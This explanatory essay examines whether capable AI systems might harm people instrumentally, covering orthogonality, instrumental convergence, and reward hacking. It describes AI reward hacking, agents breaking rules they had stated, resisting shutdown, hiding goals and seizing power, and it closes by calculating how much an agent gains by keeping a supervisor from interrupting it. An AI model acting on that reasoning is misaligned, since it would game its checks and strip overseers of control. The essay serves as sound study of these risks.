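# Could an Intelligent Machine Harm People to Reach Its Goals, and Could Anyone Predict It?

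## What it means for a machine to harm people for the sake of a goal

Instrumental harm is harm that an agent, such as an AI system, does to people because doing so helps it reach its goal. The system does not have to bear anyone ill will, and nobody has to have asked for the harm. AI safety researchers, who study how AI systems could do serious damage and how to prevent it, have long argued that capable machines might behave this way. They disagree about how likely this is and how bad the harm could be.

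In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, imagines people asking a very capable machine to find a cure for cancer as soon as possible. The machine goes through the medical literature and identifies an enormous number of candidate treatments. Testing them only on people who already have cancer would take too long, so it induces tumours in everyone and runs all the trials at once.

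This machine is working correctly. Its objective covers speed and a cure, and the plan delivers both. Theorists often model a choice by its expected utility, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability, summed over the outcomes. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the machine's objective counts only the years until a cure arrives, and fewer is better. Ordinary trials offer an even chance of a cure in 10 years or in 30, which averages 20. The tumour plan offers a 90% chance of a cure in 1 year and a 10% chance of one in 11, which averages 2. The machine chooses the tumour plan because its average wait is shorter and the calculation leaves out the harm from the tumours. Adding a penalty for harming people may not change this, because the machine would still choose the tumour plan if the penalty were worth less than 18 years of waiting.

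Russell (2022) argues in *If We Succeed* that a highly competent machine and people who cannot state completely and correctly what they want are enough to cause such a disaster. The machine does not need to become conscious and form purposes of its own.

### Agents, goals and how developers make an agent

Russell uses the word "agent" broadly, for anything that perceives and acts, including a thermostat. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, uses it more narrowly, for a system that has goals in the outside world and beliefs about that world, and does whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. In what follows, an agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to bring about some result, so a thermostat hardly qualifies. This definition leaves open whether the system has experiences, or beliefs in the full human sense.

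An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps with something else. In Russell's example, the cure is the final goal and the worldwide trial is an instrumental one. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two researchers who are very pessimistic about advanced AI, compare instrumental goals to fuel stops in *Instrumental Convergence*, a page on the site If Anyone Builds It. Drivers have all sorts of destinations, but nearly all of them have to stop for fuel at some point.

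Developers start building a present-day agent by training a language model, which is a very large neural network, to predict the next word in a huge body of text. They do not write a final goal into its code. This training gives the model a wide range of abilities and may also give it something like goals. Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, argues that people write in pursuit of their own goals, so a system that learns to imitate their writing is likely to acquire something like those goals as well. As evidence, Russell cites chatbots that have tried to talk users into marrying them. This evidence is suggestive at best, since a model could produce such lines just by continuing a familiar kind of story.

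Next, the developers train the model by reward. The model attempts a task, a grader (a person, another model or an automatic test) scores the attempt, and the training procedure adjusts the network so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more common. The score is an imperfect measure of what the developers want, so a system can learn to score highly in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Researchers call this reward hacking. More generally, a system can end up pursuing something other than what its developers or users intend, which is called misalignment.

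A model at this stage mostly answers questions. To turn it into an agent, developers connect it to tools, such as a web browser or a program that runs commands on a computer, and a user gives it a task in ordinary language. Tarsney describes the resulting loop, in which the model draws up a plan, the surrounding software carries it out, and the model revises the plan based on the results. Such an agent therefore has goals in two senses, the task the user gave it and whatever tendencies it acquired in training. The classic arguments assume a single fixed goal, so it is not obvious how well they apply to such an agent.

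### Five sources of harm

The cancer machine is easy to confuse with other machines that hurt people. Several old stories about magic, retold by the MIT mathematician Norbert Wiener in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), help distinguish these cases. Wiener read them all as stories about magic that follows a wish to the letter, but one from the *Arabian Nights* fits that description badly. In it, a fisherman frees a genie that has vowed to kill its rescuer. The genie is malicious, meaning that harm is its goal.

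In W. W. Jacobs's tale "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes on a talisman for £200. Soon afterwards an official from the factory where his son works tells him that the machinery has killed the son and that the company is sending £200 as consolation. The harm is instrumental because the son's death is the means by which the man gets the money. In a similar case from Russell, a machine with the objective of preventing climate change gets rid of people because they cause it. There people are an obstacle to the goal, whereas the cancer machine uses people to reach its goal.

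In "The Sorcerer's Apprentice," a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot stop it, and the water rises until he nearly drowns. His drowning would not help the broom fetch water, so it would be a side effect, a harm that results from pursuing a goal but does not help achieve it.

Harm can also come from two more ordinary sources, error and obedience to a harmful instruction. An agent told to clear out old test files might misread a folder name and delete a clinic's patient records by mistake. Another agent might break into a hospital's computers because a criminal told it to, so that he can demand a ransom. In that case the malice belongs to the criminal. The sources can also combine. Russell imagines a "Dr. Evil" who sets out to take over the world, deploys a badly designed system without its safeguards, and ends up destroying the world instead. This starts as misuse, but Dr. Evil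 never ordered the final disaster.

The line between instrumental harm and side effects is less clear than it looks in these stories. Suppose a machine draws so much electricity for its calculations that a hospital goes dark. The machine gains the same current that the hospital loses, and that loss is itself a harm, even though the blackout resembles a side effect because it does nothing for the calculations. So it seems better to count taking things that people need as instrumental harm, even where the suffering that follows is useless to the machine. This matters because the best-known arguments about dangerous AI are largely about machines that take resources.

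### Four questions to put to any case

Reports of AI systems behaving badly rarely arrive with a label, and the same headline could describe any of the five. These questions do most of the sorting:

1. Was the system pursuing a goal?
2. Did the harmful act help with it?
3. Did the system register that the act was harmful or forbidden?
4. Had anyone told it to do so?

| Case | Pursuing a goal? | Did the act help? | Registered as harmful or forbidden? | Told to do it? |
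|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (malice) | Yes | The killing is the goal | Yes | No |
| Cancer machine (instrumental harm) | Yes | Yes | Either way | No |
| Broom (side effect) | Yes | Flooding the boy did not | No | Only to fetch water |
| Deleted records (error) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Hospital break-in (obedience) | Yes | Yes | Either way | Yes |

The cases of the broom and the deleted records are almost alike. The difference is that the broom fetched water exactly as instructed, while the file-clearing agent got a fact wrong.

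None of these questions is easy to answer. A chatbot that produces a threat because the conversation reads like a thriller may not be pursuing any goal. Persistence is better evidence of a goal, as when someone blocks one route and the system finds another to the same result. To judge whether a harmful act was a means to a goal, we can ask how well the agent would have done the same task without it. If it would have done just as well, the act was probably not a means to anything.

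In the third question, "register" means only that information about the harm or the prohibition played a part in the system's processing, as when an agent mentions a rule in its written reasoning and then breaks it. The word does not imply guilt or feeling. Instrumental harm can occur whether or not the machine registers the harm or the prohibition, but the answer affects what to do next. Telling a machine that tumours are bad for people could help if it lacked that information, but not if it had the information and went ahead anyway.

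The fourth question can have answers between yes and no. Someone tells the cancer machine to hurry, though not to give people tumours. Telling a system to reach a goal whatever the consequences comes even closer to permitting harm, so any harm that follows is weaker evidence of what the system would do unprompted.

### Possible, likely and catastrophic

People often conflate the claims that instrumental harm by a machine is possible, that it is likely, and that it would be catastrophic. One coherent case is enough to show that it is possible. Showing that it is likely requires looking at the systems people actually build and the situations in which they use them, and counting both how often agents behaved well and how often they did not. Showing that it would be catastrophic also requires showing that the agent could succeed on a large scale against people trying to stop it.

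Some of the claims can also be true without the others. An agent that locks a colleague out of a shared computer to finish its own job does instrumental harm, and this could happen every day without threatening civilisation. The incidents of 2026, in which AI agents acted against real organisations, are far more relevant to the first two claims than to the third.

Tarsney divides the argument that power-seeking machines would endanger humanity into three premises. The first is that agents with most final goals tend by default to seek power, that is, the ability to bring about a wide range of outcomes. The second is that developers cannot be very confident, before they release a new agent, that they have trained this tendency out of it. The third is that an agent with superhuman abilities and a use for power would endanger humanity. It might take control away from people, use that control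 for final goals that are ruinous for them, or do terrible things to get it. Tarsney defends only a version of the first premise and is unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves, because it remains unclear how hard such tendencies are to remove. Yudkowsky and Soares accept all three premises. They write that with machines smarter than people "the issue is not malice, but indifference", and they expect the result to be reliably bad for humans. Both sides accept much of the first premise, so showing that a machine could harm people to reach its goals does little to settle their dispute.

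### From Wiener to Bostrom

In Wiener's account, a machine can harm people when its purpose is badly chosen. By 1960, some checkers programs learned from the record of earlier games and could beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of play. Wiener concluded that machines could go beyond their makers' understanding, and do it so fast that nobody would know when to switch them off. The worst case in his article is a machine that learns from a war game when to launch missiles. If the rules for winning the game differ from what the country really wants, the machine may win on points in a way that destroys the country. Wiener wrote that people had therefore better be sure that "the purpose put into the machine is the purpose which we really ...".

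Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, made a bolder claim in a March 2008 conference talk, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009). He argued that a sufficiently powerful chess robot would act to stop people from unplugging it, because it could not play chess once unplugged. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and take resources, regardless of who got hurt. The same reasoning would apply to almost any goal and any design. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007), the paper behind the talk, calls these tendencies "drives" and says they will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. If that is right, Wiener's advice is not enough, because a purpose that looks harmless can still lead to harm.

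In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) kept the idea but objected to the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge. Most people have good instrumental reasons to file a tax return, for example, without having a drive to do so. Bostrom divided the argument into two theses. Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would find the same instrumental goals useful, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. The orthogonality thesis is the claim that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal. This second thesis is a reply to the objection that the machine in Russell's example, if clever enough to cure cancer, would know better than to do it by harming people. In a footnote, Bostrom limited the thesis to a claim about which combinations of intelligence and goals are logically possible. It does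 not imply that it would be easy to give a superintelligent machine a particular goal, including one that respects human beings.

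## Whether high intelligence would bring good goals with it

Human history gives some support to the objection that a clever enough machine would know better than to harm people. *Is Superintelligence Necessarily Moral?*, by the philosopher Leonard Dung (2024), cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who pointed out that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany. Werner Heisenberg is perhaps the most striking exception.

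But those scientists were all human. Bostrom notes that members of an intelligent social species might well be loyal to their group, resent free-riders and care somewhat about their reputation, while a machine need not have any of these motives. So even if intelligence does make people behave better, it may do so through motives that a machine lacks.

### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". Orthogonal means at right angles. On a graph of intelligence against goals, more or less every point is a possible agent.

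Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and working out how to reach a goal. That skill can serve any goal. The same kind of search could find a plan for curing cancer, making as many paperclips as possible, or counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

The words "more or less" allow for a few exceptions, none of which rules out a highly intelligent machine with a terrible goal. A very simple system may not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal. A goal also has to be connected to a system's decisions to count as the system's goal, and that takes some processing power. Finally, an intelligent agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

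People often support the thesis with the philosopher David Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Believing that it is raining makes you take an umbrella only if you want to stay dry. Similarly, a machine could believe that tumours make people suffer and do nothing about it, unless it already wanted people not to suffer.

Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's controversial view that beliefs alone cannot motivate action. Even if some moral beliefs can, a machine might have a desire strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever forming them. It might also be so alien that it has nothing much like beliefs and desires.

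### Possible goals and probable goals

Bostrom's thesis includes no estimate of how likely an intelligent machine is to have any particular goal. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) calls the scenario of a paperclip-making machine highly unrealistic because the scenario assumes an absolute separation between intelligence and values. That may be a good reason to think such a machine is unlikely, but Bostrom's thesis is only that it is possible.

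Supporters of the thesis blur this distinction too. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a shift from "a clever machine could have harmful goals" to "there is a substantial chance that it will", and then to "intelligence tells us nothing about goals, so harmful ones are almost certain". In an informal poll for the essay, 14 of 16 people took the thesis to mean that intelligence and goals have little or no relationship. In a second poll with different wording, 10 of 13 chose answers about possibility. These polls are too small to show how common the confusion is, but the essay is right that arguments for the possibility give almost no support to the other two claims.

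There are reasons to think that capable machines are more likely to have good goals than if their goals were chosen at random. Nearly all developers want systems whose goals are compatible with human life, so if those goals are about as easy to instil as any others, most capable machines will have them. The philosopher Peter Railton, whose argument Dung discusses, suggests that learning to respond to moral considerations and learning to respond to facts may depend on each other. Part of his evidence is that psychopaths have cognitive deficits. If he is right, a machine without any moral sensitivity might also be bad at other things.

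Bostrom guessed the opposite in 2012, writing that it would be easier to build a machine with a simple goal like counting sand than one with human-like values. His guess fits language models poorly, since they learn from text that people wrote. But Dung offers some evidence for it from reinforcement learning, the training by reward described earlier. Developers can choose more or less any scoring rule and train a system to score extremely well on it. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles indefinitely because doing so collected points. Those systems were narrow, and Dung leaves open whether any scoring rule could produce a machine that is good at a wide range of real tasks.

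### Whether moral truths would move a machine

A more ambitious objection starts from moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks. *Against Coercion* (2026) argues that if moral truths are real in the way mathematical truths are, people and AI have a decent chance of coming to agree on them.

Realism alone would not be enough. The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, lists three things that would all have to be true:

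1. Objective moral truths exist.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what they are.
3. Any such agent that learns them is compelled to act on them.

The third condition is a form of moral internalism, the view that moral judgement and motivation necessarily go together. Häggström calls the three conditions together the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts that they all hold, but does not rule it out. *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true*, an essay by a critic of Bostrom's thesis, puts the probability of moral realism at about 85%. On that estimate, the chance that all three conditions hold is at most about 85% and could be much lower.

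Philosophers who work on the nature of morality are divided. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of them accepted or leaned towards realism. About 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism, and about 45% rejected it or leaned towards rejecting it. Multiplying 65% by 41% would not give the share who hold both views, because realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Even if internalism is true, a machine that gives good moral advice may still harm people. Dung imagines a professor of ethics who gives excellent moral advice and feels no inclination to follow it. Strict internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor is sincerely making moral judgements, as opposed to just using the words. So if a machine said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, they would conclude that it had never really judged killing to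 be wrong.

A realist could answer that a truly rational machine would make the judgement sincerely. Bostrom replies that a machine can be extremely good at planning without being rational in this fuller sense. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony on a Tuesday over a mild ache on any other day. This preference may well be irrational, but he could still be brilliant at planning.

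Even a machine that acted on the true morality might not be good for us. Häggström cites a scenario from Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to produce as much pleasure as possible. Human brains do this inefficiently, so a perfectly moral machine would turn our matter into something that produces more pleasure. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers machines that follow Kant's ethics instead. They would have a duty not to lie to people or kill them, but they might not care whether people flourish.

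Moral realism has a more practical drawback for developers. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that realists disagree radically about which moral claims are true, and that realism supplies no method for getting from data about human behaviour to the correct values.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept the thesis as Bostrom means it. Their complaint is about how people use it to argue that AI could wipe out humanity. They set out that argument roughly as follows:

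1. Machines far more intelligent than people are a realistic prospect, and people could not control them.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. So such machines put humanity's existence at risk.

Müller and Cannon think that both premises are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each, in which case the conclusion does not follow. The first is about general intelligence, which includes the ability to step back from a task and ask whether it is worth doing. The second is about instrumental intelligence, which is skill at reaching a goal that somebody has already set.

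Müller and Cannon illustrate the problem with the board game Go. Existing Go programs can beat any human player, but they threaten nobody because they consider nothing beyond the board. A dangerous Go machine would have to think more widely. It might realise that it cannot win if someone switches it off, or that it could rob a bank to bribe its opponent. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine capable of such thoughts would never consider that some things matter more than winning at Go.

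Müller and Cannon consider two ways to save the argument. Perhaps no goal is better than any other, so the machine has nothing to discover. Or perhaps the machine would see that its goal was bad but have no motivation to change it. They reply that both are large extra assumptions that need defending. They still think that a machine with only instrumental intelligence could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

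Häggström answers that the argument requires only instrumental intelligence. A superintelligent Go machine could certainly consider the claim that killing everyone is bad, other things being equal, but it might not accept it, because greater intelligence also makes an agent less likely to accept falsehoods. If "bad" means "fewer games won" to this machine, and killing everyone would not change the number of wins, then the claim is false by the machine's standard.

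Reflection would not normally change the goal either. Suppose a machine that maximises paperclips considers whether to preserve ecosystems instead. Its only standard for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips, and switching would mean fewer of them, so it keeps its goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip unless the first machine changes its goal, and promises it a mountain of paperclips if it does. The first machine would then switch because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

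This is a good answer for a machine with one fixed final goal that settles every comparison. Häggström admits that it is somewhat circular, since the possibility of such stable goals is part of the theory being challenged. Today's agents combine a user's task with a loose set of tendencies from training, so they may be more like people, who sometimes reconsider their goals.

However, an agent that can revise its goals can also make them worse. Müller and Cannon show that general intelligence would make reflection possible, but they don't show that reflection would make a machine safe. They say there are some arguments for the view that human extinction would be ethically best, and that a superintelligent machine might come to accept this view.

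### Whether language models read instructions like a genie

A less philosophical objection is that today's language models usually understand what people mean, unlike the machines in the classic examples, which follow instructions far too literally.

Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini develop this argument in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe* (2023). In an older experiment, researchers wanted a system to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's underside. The system learned to flip the red brick over, which raised the underside without any stacking. With an agent built on a language model, a user can write "put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos", and the model can use common sense to work out what the user means. The user can also add "do not harm humans". People can read such an agent's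 goals and plans because it keeps them in ordinary sentences.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini apply this to an estimate by the researcher Joe Carlsmith, which implies about a 10% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI once machines reach roughly human-level general ability. Cutting two of Carlsmith's factors by 90% and another by half lowers the result to about 0.05%. Smaller cuts lower it to 1.9%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini chose the size of each cut using their own judgement, so the figures illustrate the argument but add no evidence for it.

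In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2026) tried Russell's example on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that was by then far from the best available. He asked it to imagine it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would consider giving every living human tumours to speed up the research. It refused, on the grounds that its goal would be to save lives and eradicate suffering.

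Thorstad's test is decent evidence that a model would not overlook the harm, and it makes the pure genie story less plausible. But he described the harmful plan himself and asked the model to judge it. The model had no laboratory, no deadline and nothing to gain from the tumours. Its answer may differ from what an agent would do if it came across such a plan in the middle of a job.

*SciFi-Benchmark* (2025) treats a model's grasp of ethics and human intentions as a challenge to the orthogonality thesis. But the thesis is about goals, not moral reasoning, as Dung's paper points out. A machine could write excellent ethics papers and still have no goal that would lead it to act on their conclusions.

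In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett (2023) argues that GPT-4 could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, and that Yudkowsky and Soares had expected it to be hard to get such judgements into a usable form. Soares thinks the hard part was always getting a machine to care about good outcomes. In a later post, Barnett grants that GPT-4 might understand morality without caring about it, but finds it more plausible that its training simply worked.

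### Understanding a rule, stating it and following it

Part of this dispute is about the word "care". Whether an agent cares is harder to test than whether a rule governs what it does. Suppose an agent has to finish a report for a clinic by the end of the day, and the quickest way is to open patient files that its instructions forbid it to open. The agent understands the rule if it can work out which files the rule covers, and it states the rule if it writes that it must not open them. The rule governs its behaviour if it leaves the files closed because of the rule, even when opening them would get the report done.

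An AI model can answer correctly about a rule and still break it. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), a report by an organisation that tests AI models, describes systems that exploited bugs in the scoring code instead of solving the problem. The systems cheated even though they showed awareness that users did not want this and disavowed cheating when asked about it. In some of the 2026 incidents, agents also noted that an act was out of bounds and then did it. METR's cases involve cheating on tests, not injuring people.

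A user's instruction may be perfectly clear, but the developers have already trained the model by reward, and that training may have favoured whatever scored well. This weakens Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's claim that plain-language instructions effectively eliminate the problem of badly chosen rewards.

To find out whether a rule governs an agent's behaviour, a tester has to make breaking it possible and useful. One run in which the clinic's files stay closed proves little, since the agent may never have noticed them. A better test would run the task many times with the rule and many times with permission to open the files, changing nothing else. Suppose the agent opens the files in 90 of 100 runs with permission and in 2 of 100 runs with the rule. The rule would then be making a large difference, but 2 failures in 100 would still be far too many if thousands of clinics used the agent.

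The tester should also reword the rule, make it a bigger obstacle to the agent's goal, and remove signs that the task is a test, in case the agent follows the rule only when someone seems to be checking. None of this requires the agent to have human-like feelings about patients. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues that safety depends on whether a system rejects dangerous options in the situations it actually meets. Russell's cancer machine would be much harder to test this way, because nobody could safely give it the power to infect everyone to see whether it would refrain.

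## Why agents with different goals may find the same harmful steps useful

Some researchers worry even about a machine whose only goal is to count grains of sand. Their reason is instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with different goals may find the same steps useful. If the sand-counter, the cancer machine and a chess robot would all benefit from more computing power and from staying switched on, then a harmless goal is weak evidence of a harmless agent. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, treat this worry about power-seeking machines as one of two influential arguments that AI could cause a catastrophe.

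### Bostrom's list and the paperclip maximiser

Bostrom developed Omohundro's "drives" into a list of five instrumental goals, with reasons and exceptions for each:

- An agent would usually benefit from staying in operation, since it could then keep working towards its goal. A program that can copy itself may not need any particular copy to survive.
- It would benefit from keeping its final goal, since a future version with a different goal would stop working on the present one. But it might adopt a new final goal, such as honouring its agreements, if others would then trust it enough to make deals.
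- Greater intelligence would improve its decisions. An agent with reliable expert advice may not need it, though, and thinking has costs. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt, whose larva swims around until it finds a rock, attaches itself for good and then digests part of its own brain.
- Better technology would let it get more out of the same materials, provided the gain exceeds the cost of developing the technology and learning to use it.
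- Energy, matter and computing power can serve almost any project. An agent that has no cheap way to get or use them, or that faces equally powerful rivals, may still do better not to try for more.

The standard thought experiment is the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligent machine whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It acquires steel and electricity because they let it make more paperclips, and it makes itself clever enough to design better factories. If someone switched it off or reprogrammed it to make staplers, it would lose nearly all the paperclips it could ever make, so it has a reason to prevent both.

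Bostrom points out that people might be threats to a machine like this and are certainly physical resources. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher Dmitri Gallow quotes Yudkowsky making the second point: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". The machine might cooperate with people while it needed their mines and power stations. Bostrom warns that a similar machine, one that calculates the digits of pi, would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to do better by destroying humanity.

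This story is easy to follow because it leaves out nearly everything that might stop the machine. The paperclip maximiser has one goal with no upper limit, cares about nothing else, and is capable enough to take on all of humanity. Real agents may differ from it in all these respects, so it helps to state the argument's assumptions.

### The argument in four premises

1. Certain things, such as staying in operation and having more resources, would help an agent with most final goals.
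2. Most capable agents would therefore pursue those things.
3. Most would pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.
4. Some would succeed, because people could not stop them.

If all four are true, people get hurt on an enormous scale, even if nobody ever builds a machine that wishes them harm.

Thorstad distinguishes the first three claims, which are easy to confuse. Bostrom's definition of convergence moves directly from what would help agents to what they are likely to pursue, while Bales and colleagues define it only as a claim about what would help. When the claims are confused, evidence about what would help agents can seem to support the much stronger claim that machines would disempower humanity.

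### Helpful compared with what?

Energy is useful for almost any project, and an agent can trade whatever it does not use. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, the philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin questions whether more energy is therefore always better. The natural view is that an act promotes a goal if it makes success more likely. Sharadin argues that, if promotion is a matter of probability, we have to compare the act with a specific alternative.

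His example is a man called Brett, who is more likely to achieve almost any goal he might have by eating people than by eating poison. This is a reason to avoid Brett only if he has nothing else to eat.

Sharadin thinks the case for convergence has the same flaw. Taking an extreme amount of resources would help with nearly any goal if the alternative were having none, but with only some goals if the alternative were a moderate amount. Someone who wants a stick of gum from the corner shop is as sure of getting it with $1 as with $1 million. Few agents will ever have to choose between an extreme amount and nothing, and people could make that choice rarer still by guaranteeing every agent a moderate amount.

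Bostrom had already described how a modest goal could lead a machine to acquire resources without limit. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them and then count them again to be sure. Each recount makes success slightly more certain, so the machine keeps recounting and acquires more resources to do it. However, Bostrom adds that this happens only if the extra checking has no relevant downside for the machine and it has nothing better to do. A machine that accepted 99.9% certainty, or that had another task to do, would stop recounting.

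Yudkowsky and Soares have a better reply on If Anyone Builds It. They expect a superintelligent machine to care about "a hundred or ten thousand or ten million strange things", and a single open-ended preference among them would give it a use for more resources. Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of goals are open-ended. An agent with 100 goals, each drawn independently, would have about an 87% chance of having at least one open-ended goal. This largely answers the example of the gum, because people who want gum also want other things. But an agent with many goals is also more likely to have one that protects people, so its behavior depends a lot on how it weighs its goals against each other.

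### Why an agent might not pursue what would help it

Being a billionaire would probably help Gallow get what he wants. He is not trying to become one, because he values the money less than the time it would take, and he would probably fail anyway. Thorstad says he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. He has plenty of uses for the money, but he also cares about other people, fairness and the rule of law. So an agent may have a use for something and still not pursue it, because doing so would take more time or effort than it is worth or would damage something else the agent values.

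Some people reply that the costs would be much lower for a superintelligent machine. Gallow answers that a cost is just something an agent does not want, so anyone who says the costs would be low is assuming something about what the machine wants. His answer seems right for costs like tedium or guilt, but not for the risk of failure, which greater ability would usually reduce whatever the machine wanted.

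Gallow tests how much follows from rationality alone by imagining a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how much Sia likes it. Every outcome's utility has the same expected value, is as likely to be above that value as below it, and is independent of the others. Sia then chooses the option with the highest expected utility.

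For any two acts with different expected consequences, Sia is exactly as likely to prefer one as the other. If we know only that Sia can either seize a power station or take up gardening, the two choices are equally likely. Gallow finds some biases when Sia has three or more options.

One bias is towards acts that leave less to chance. The value of an act with many possible results is an average, which tends to be middling, whereas an act with one certain result can be very good or very bad. The certain act is therefore more likely to be either the best option or the worst.

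Sia is also biased towards acts that leave more choices for later. Suppose there are ten prizes, and Sia can either take today's, which ends the game, or wait for tomorrow's. Sia takes today's prize only if Sia prefers it to the other nine. If each prize is equally likely to be Sia's favourite, there is a 90% chance that Sia waits.

For a similar reason, Sia tends to keep its desires. Sia might soon have to choose between A and B, but first be able to change its desires so that it would choose A. Keeping its desires leaves two outcomes open (A or B with the old desires), while changing them leaves only one (A with the new desires). If all three are equally likely to be Sia's favourite, it keeps its desires two times out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality does not require an agent to preserve its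 goals. Both claims could be true, because an agent might usually keep its goals even if dropping them would not be irrational.

Gallow finds no general bias towards the rest of Bostrom's list, including survival. In one example, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one-in-six chance of death. If it survives, it gets the same choice again. Because playing can lead to more choices, a Sia with random desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

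Even if agents are biased towards an act, they may still be unlikely to choose it. Gallow notes that people asked to pick a number between one and a billion are more likely to pick 500,000,000 than 456,034, but hardly anyone will pick either.

These results are less comforting than they sound, because an agent with randomly drawn desires would be very dangerous even without convergence. Gallow also proves that when Sia has *n* options, it has at least a 1 in 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> chance of choosing any particular one. So if one of four options is to wipe out humanity, Sia has at least a 12.5% chance of choosing it.

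In the model, how much an agent likes one outcome is also unrelated to how much it likes similar ones, which isn't true of most goals we know of. An agent that likes a world with a million paperclips will probably like a world with a million and one. If goals have patterns like this, steel may be useful for many of the outcomes an agent likes. Developers also don't pick goals at random, as Gallow knows. His results are a good reason to doubt that rationality alone makes agents seek resources, but they don't show how trained agents behave. He thinks finding out will take careful empirical work.

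### How far an agent would go

Most people pursue money to some extent, but far fewer rob banks, and almost nobody tries to take over the world. Part of the reason is that they would fail, though Thorstad thinks most people also find the prospect unappealing. So the third premise, that most capable agents would go to catastrophic lengths, needs its own argument.

The usual argument is that developers will release misaligned agents, but Thorstad points out that a small misalignment would not be enough to make an agent dangerous. A machine that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but almost certainly harmless. He describes two kinds of misalignment that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an agent gives far too little weight to people losing control. In "rapid swamping", it gives that loss a reasonable weight but values some other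 goal so highly that the gains outweigh it.

Training has produced some odd goals. Researchers rewarded one agent for reducing the number of dry tomatoes it could see, and it learned to put a bucket over its head. Others trained an agent to open chests with keys, but it came to value the keys, and when there were plenty it collected them and ignored the chests. Such mistakes could also be hard to detect in a more capable system, because a machine that wanted to disempower humanity would have a good reason to hide that goal.

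Thorstad accepts that some mistakes of this kind will escape notice. But many of the examples involve very simple systems, and he expects broader training to make such errors rarer and milder. A language model, for instance, can explain why hoarding keys is the wrong way to open chests. But as the last section showed, a model that can explain this may not act on it. The examples are good evidence that training can instil the wrong goal, but they do little to show that this goal would outweigh everything else.

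The bank robbery example is also limited, because Thorstad refrains from robbing the bank out of care for other people, and whether a machine would care is in dispute. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligent machine to have goals that are not "best fulfilled by today's humans being happy and alive and free". They grant that a machine could care deeply about people, but they doubt that current methods would produce one that does.

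They also give a reason for such a machine to act against people who are leaving it alone. People who have built one superintelligent machine could build another, and the first would then have to share resources with a rival or might even be destroyed by it. It would therefore want to stop people soon, perhaps before it was ready. This argument is plausible for a machine with open-ended goals and little concern for people, but it does not show that most machines would be like that.

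Such a machine might still fail. Bostrom acknowledges that rivals of similar power complicate his argument, and people might use some machines to keep others in check. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the machines could form a coalition, which would have the same reasons as a single machine to keep everyone else out. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, explains why such a machine would be harder to contain than an ordinary accident. Nuclear contamination is difficult to clean up, but unlike such a machine, it does not try to spread or outwit the people cleaning it up. People could still succeed in containing the machine despite this added difficulty.

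### A supervisor who sometimes stops the job

The same reasoning applies to everyday jobs. Suppose an agent succeeds at a task 90% of the time if nobody interrupts it, and a supervisor stops it 30% of the time. Its chance of success falls to 0.9 × 0.7, or 63%. If it could keep the supervisor from stepping in, its chance of success would rise by 27 percentage points.

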